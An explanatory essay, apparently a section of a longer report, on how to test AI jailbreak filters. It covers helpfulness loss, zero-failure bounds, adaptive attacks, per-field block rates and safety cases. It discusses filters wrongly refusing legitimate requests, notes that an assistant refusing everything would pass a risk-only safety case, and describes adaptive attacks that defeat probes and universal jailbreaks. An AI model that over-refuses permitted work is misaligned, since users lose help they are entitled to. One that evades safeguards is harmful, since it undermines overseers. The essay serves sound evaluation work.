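A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. Chance can produce large differences in a small test, so the differences seen there are seldom significant. A developer who wanted to report "no significant loss of helpfulness" could therefore make that result more likely by testing fewer requests.

Drug regulators have a better method for a similar problem, showing that a new medicine isn't much worse than an existing one. In a non-inferiority test, the drug company chooses the largest acceptable loss, called the margin, before the trial. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the trial succeeds only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the loss lies below the margin. The interval is the range of losses reasonably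 compatible with the data.

For a filter, let $A_{\text{off}}$ be the share of harmless requests that the system answers well with its safeguards off, and $A_{\text{on}}$ the share with them on. The loss is $L = A_{\text{off}} - A_{\text{on}}$, and the developer has to show that

$$\text{upper end of the 95\% interval for } L \;<\; M$$

where $M$ is the margin. Both versions should answer the same $n$ requests. Let $b$ be the number that only the unguarded version answers well, and $c$ the number that only the guarded version does, which can happen because models vary their answers. Then approximately

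$$L = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{interval} = L \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With invented results and a margin of one percentage point, three tests might come out like this:

| Requests | $b$ | $c$ | Estimated loss, in points | 95% interval, in points | Shows a loss below 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 4 | 0 | −2.8 to 2.8 | No |
| 1,000 | 12 | 8 | 0.4 | −0.5 to 1.3 | No |
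| 20,000 | 240 | 160 | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 | Yes |

In the smallest test, the two versions did equally well, but the true loss could still be 2.8 points. The developer could truthfully report "no significant difference" after either of the first two tests. Only the third test supports a claim that the loss is acceptably small, even though it found a significant loss. The FDA guidance includes examples of both a nonsignificant difference that doesn't support such a claim and a significant loss small enough to be acceptable.

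The developer shouldn't be the only one to choose the margin. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, a margin of one percentage point would allow 10,000 failures a day. A narrower margin also needs a larger test. The width of the confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number of test requests, so halving the width takes about four times as many requests.

Careless testing makes non-inferiority easier to show, since a test that can't detect differences will show none between two versions even if one is worse. EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft from the European drug regulator, calls the ability to detect real differences "assay sensitivity". The humanities test that didn't reveal a model's refusal of nearly all maths questions had no sensitivity to that loss. Drug trials can check their sensitivity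 by adding a placebo group. Tests of filters could add a version that is deliberately too strict. If the helpfulness test can't distinguish that version from the unguarded model, its results can't support a claim of no loss.

*NOMOS* (2026) has a good example of a paired comparison, although it studied a program that checks an AI agent's actions against a written policy, not a jailbreak filter. On a set of retail tasks, the agent passed 239 times without the program and 229 times with it. But 52 of the passes without the program broke the policy, compared with 11 of the passes with it. The share of runs that completed the task without a violation was 6.8 percentage points higher with the program (95% interval, 2.0 to 11.8).

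The program produced an overall gain even though many of its refusals appeared to be mistakes. When the researchers replayed successful unguarded runs from two sets of tasks, the program would have refused 109 actions, 57 of which a judge model considered permitted. A combined score is useful for deciding whether to install such a program, but developers should still report wrongful refusals separately.

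### What zero failures can show

Suppose a filter blocks none of $n$ harmless requests. If the true block rate is $p$ and the requests are independent, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting it to 5% gives an upper limit for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. A surgeon with no complications in 100 operations could still have a complication rate of 3%. To rule out a block rate of 0.05%, a tester needs $3/0.0005 = 6{,}000$ harmless requests with no blocks.

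A very good filter could still fail that test by chance. If its true block rate were 0.02%, it would block 1.2 of the 6,000 requests on average, and the chance of seeing no blocks would be only about 30%. A tester who expects a rate close to the limit should plan a larger sample and calculate a confidence interval from the number of blocks observed.

The rule also works for attacks if testers draw them at random from a fixed collection. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for two models among 1,000 random combinations of known techniques. By the rule, up to 0.3% of all such combinations could still be universal jailbreaks. Their toolkit can produce more than 100 million combinations, so that could be more than 300,000 jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore reports a minimum cost of finding a jailbreak with the toolkit, more than $14,000 for these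 two models, and doesn't certify them as secure.

The rule assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. Adaptive attacks break both assumptions, because the attacker bases each attempt on what earlier ones revealed. Six thousand failures may lead to a method that then works almost every time. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack on Anthropic's filters took about 660,000 queries, so a tester who stopped it after 6,000 would probably have seen no universal jailbreak.

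Repeating an automated attack also adds less evidence than the number of attempts suggests. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice, independently, on an undefended model and found a correlation of 0.62 between the harmful requests on which each run succeeded. For $k$ requests with $m$ runs each and a correlation of $\rho$ between runs, the equivalent number of independent trials is roughly

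$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Ten runs on each of 100 requests would provide about as much information as 152 independent trials, rather than 1,000. If every jailbreak attempt failed, the upper limit on the jailbreak success rate would be about 2%, not 0.3%.

Counting attackers is safer than counting attempts. If 50 teams work separately for 40 hours each and none succeeds, up to about 6% of similar teams might still succeed in the same time. That is a weaker result than a tiny rate per attempt but closer to what the developer needs to know. Clymer and colleagues go further and plot, for each attacker, how many of that attacker's harmful requests had been answered after each hour of work.

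### Losses that an average hides

A service's overall block rate is the average of the rates in different fields, weighted by their share of traffic:

$$r = \sum_i w_i r_i$$

If all the blocks fall on one field that makes up 1% of traffic, an overall block rate of 0.05% means $0.0005/0.01 = 5\%$ in that field. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, that would be 500 blocks among the field's 10,000 requests. If blocks fell at random among those requests, a specialist who sent 20 would have about a 64% chance of being blocked at least once.

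A random sample of traffic is a poor way to detect this. Out of 6,000 requests, only about 60 would come from the field, and the filter would block about three of them. To rule out a block rate of 0.5% for these specialists, a tester would need 600 of their requests without a block, and would have to read about 60,000 random requests to find that many. Collecting requests directly from the specialists is much easier.

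The margin therefore has to apply to each field separately, and the developer has to name the fields in advance. Virology and software security testing are obvious candidates. The requests should come from real work in those fields, because exam questions can miss the practical tasks that trigger a filter.

### A curve instead of one point

A filter's results at a single threshold don't show whether a rival filter is better or only stricter. Suppose filter A stops 90% of attacks and filter B stops 95% when each blocks 0.5% of harmless requests, but A stops 80% and B only 60% when each blocks 0.05%. A would be the better choice for a general chatbot, even though a comparison at 0.5% alone would favor B. Plotting the share of attacks stopped against the share of harmless requests blocked, across many thresholds, would show both results.

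Developers can easily draw such a curve from recorded prompts, but it may be a poor guide to how a filter performs against real attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a linear probe that gave a harmful prompt a higher score than a harmless one 93% of the time. Once an attacker optimised the prompts against it, the probe blocked none of them, because the attack had moved their scores into the harmless range.

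Attackers therefore need a new chance to break the filter at every threshold on the curve. That would be very expensive with human attackers, so testing three or four thresholds may be a reasonable compromise, with the most effort spent on the one the developer plans to use. The developer should also publish each threshold and the kind of requests used to set it, since the filter may block a different share of harmless requests in another collection.

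### When results expire

A test result applies to one version of a system and to the attacks known at the time. In January 2026, Anthropic reported no universal jailbreak against its newest filter. A month later, the UK AI Security Institute published its automated attack method. In April, according to CNAS, the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. Davies, who works on the institute's attacks, has said that his team develops more sophisticated methods each time the defenders make progress.

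The developer should repeat both tests after changing the model, the filter, the rules or the threshold. A new kind of attack is a reason to repeat the attack test even if the product hasn't changed. A change in users can make the helpfulness test outdated too, for example when a chatbot that mostly answered students starts to attract professional researchers.

Freezing the system during the test is awkward if part of the defence is fixing weaknesses quickly. Clymer and colleagues suggest including the repair process in the test, but on a faster schedule than after release. In their example, the developer updates the safeguards every 24 hours after release. During the test, the developer also updates them each time an attacker gets three harmful requests answered, because someone with a universal jailbreak could otherwise get through the whole list of harmful requests before the first repair.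 A developer who tests this way has to repeat the helpfulness test after the repairs, since each repair may block more legitimate requests.

### Published guidance and safety cases

Most published guidance covers the attack half of this design well. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and judges whether all this is enough. The institute wants third parties to gather the evidence or assess it. None of the steps tests how many legitimate requests the safeguards block.

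The last step is close to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, takes its definition of a safety case from a UK Ministry of Defence standard and applies it to AI misuse. Some safety cases argue that a model isn't capable of serious harm, but once a model is, the argument has to rest on the safeguards.

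Clymer and colleagues, who include researchers from the UK institute, wrote a full example for an imaginary developer. Its main claim is that the assistant adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm. To support this, the developer converts the attackers' results into an estimate of risk. Let $Q$ be the number of harmful requests a novice would make per day with an unguarded model, and $E(r)$ the extra time needed to get $r$ answers past the safeguards. The model assumes that safeguards delay the novice without otherwise changing the project:

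$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{pre}}$ is the chance of success after a given time without safeguards, and $p_{\text{post}}$ is the chance after the same time with them. Suppose a novice takes 30 days to get 60 answers from an unguarded model, and those answers give a 10% chance of success. If the safeguards add 50 days, the novice reaches the same 10% chance after 80 days. If ten people try each year, and six would persist for 30 days but only two for 80, the expected number of successes falls from 0.6 to 0.2 a year. This ignores anyone who succeeds sooner. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant.

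This is more informative than an attack success rate because it connects the attackers' effort to the harm. But the result depends on guesses about how many people would try and how soon they would give up. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also say the approach is hard to justify if a few answers could cause serious harm, or if harm could occur before the developer had time to respond. In one simulation with example numbers, risk passed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, which left enough time for a repair within one month.

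None of the claims in their argument limits the loss to legitimate users, so an assistant that refused every request would satisfy it. That isn't a mistake in a safety case, whose purpose is to show that risk is low. A claim of no trade-off needs a second argument with its own limit:

$$\text{added risk} \le T \quad\text{and}\quad L_i < M_i \text{ for every group of users } i$$

where $T$ is the largest acceptable risk. The same frozen system has to satisfy both conditions.

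*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, comes closer to this. It recommends that companies report how their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, including false-positive rates on harmless prompts, and how easily attackers can get past them. Companies would report separately for each major version of a product, since one model may have different safeguards for different customers. The paper also recommends special access for vetted researchers. If a developer relies on such access to keep the loss of helpfulness small, the helpfulness test should count the researchers who are turned away and the time the others spend waiting.

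### Repeating the test outside the company

An outsider who can't repeat the test has to trust the developer's choices. Publishing every harmful request and successful jailbreak would be dangerous, but a trusted evaluator can hold them privately. SecureBio gives developers only summary scores on its private tests, withholds the solutions, and forbids developers to train on the tasks. Timm and colleagues offer an unredacted version of their report to governments, AI developers and established security researchers.

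Independent researchers have a harder time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe confidentiality agreements that stop researchers from publishing what they find (*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). Trying to get harmful answers from a model also breaks the companies' usage policies, and it is often unclear whether the legal protection offered to people who report ordinary software flaws covers jailbreaks.

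Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. With this kind of access, METR could in principle compare a model with and without its safety filters. To test a claim of no trade-off, it would also need samples of legitimate requests and permission to publish unfavourable results about the filters' effect on users.

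### The requirements in one table

| Requirement | What the developer should publish | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| One frozen system | The versions, rules and thresholds used in both tests | Combining one filter's robustness with another's low refusal rate |
| An unguarded comparison | Results on the same requests with the safeguards off | Confusing the effect of the safeguards with the model's own limits |
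| Forbidden tasks fixed in advance | The list, or a sealed copy held by an outside body | Presenting a change of rules as a better filter |
| A checked grader | The pass mark and the grader's error rates | Missing jailbreaks that worked |
| Adaptive attackers | Their access, skills, hours, attempts and pay | Reporting resistance only to old or cheap attacks |
| A margin chosen in advance | The largest acceptable loss for each group of users | Deciding afterwards that a loss is small |
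| A non-inferiority result | A 95% interval that lies wholly below the margin | Treating a small test as proof of no loss |
| A sensitive helpfulness test | The score of a deliberately over-strict version | Using a test that couldn't have detected a loss |
| Enough harmless requests | About $3/p$ requests without a block to rule out a rate of $p$ | Reading zero blocks as a rate of zero |
| Results for each field | Block rates and answer quality on specialists' real work | Hiding a 5% rate behind an average of 0.05% |
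| Several thresholds | Robustness and false positives at each, with fresh attacks | Mistaking a stricter setting for a better filter |
| Outside repetition | The evaluator's access, funding and right to publish | Relying on the developer's own choices |
| An expiry rule | The test date and the changes that require a new test | Applying an old result to a new model, filter or attack |
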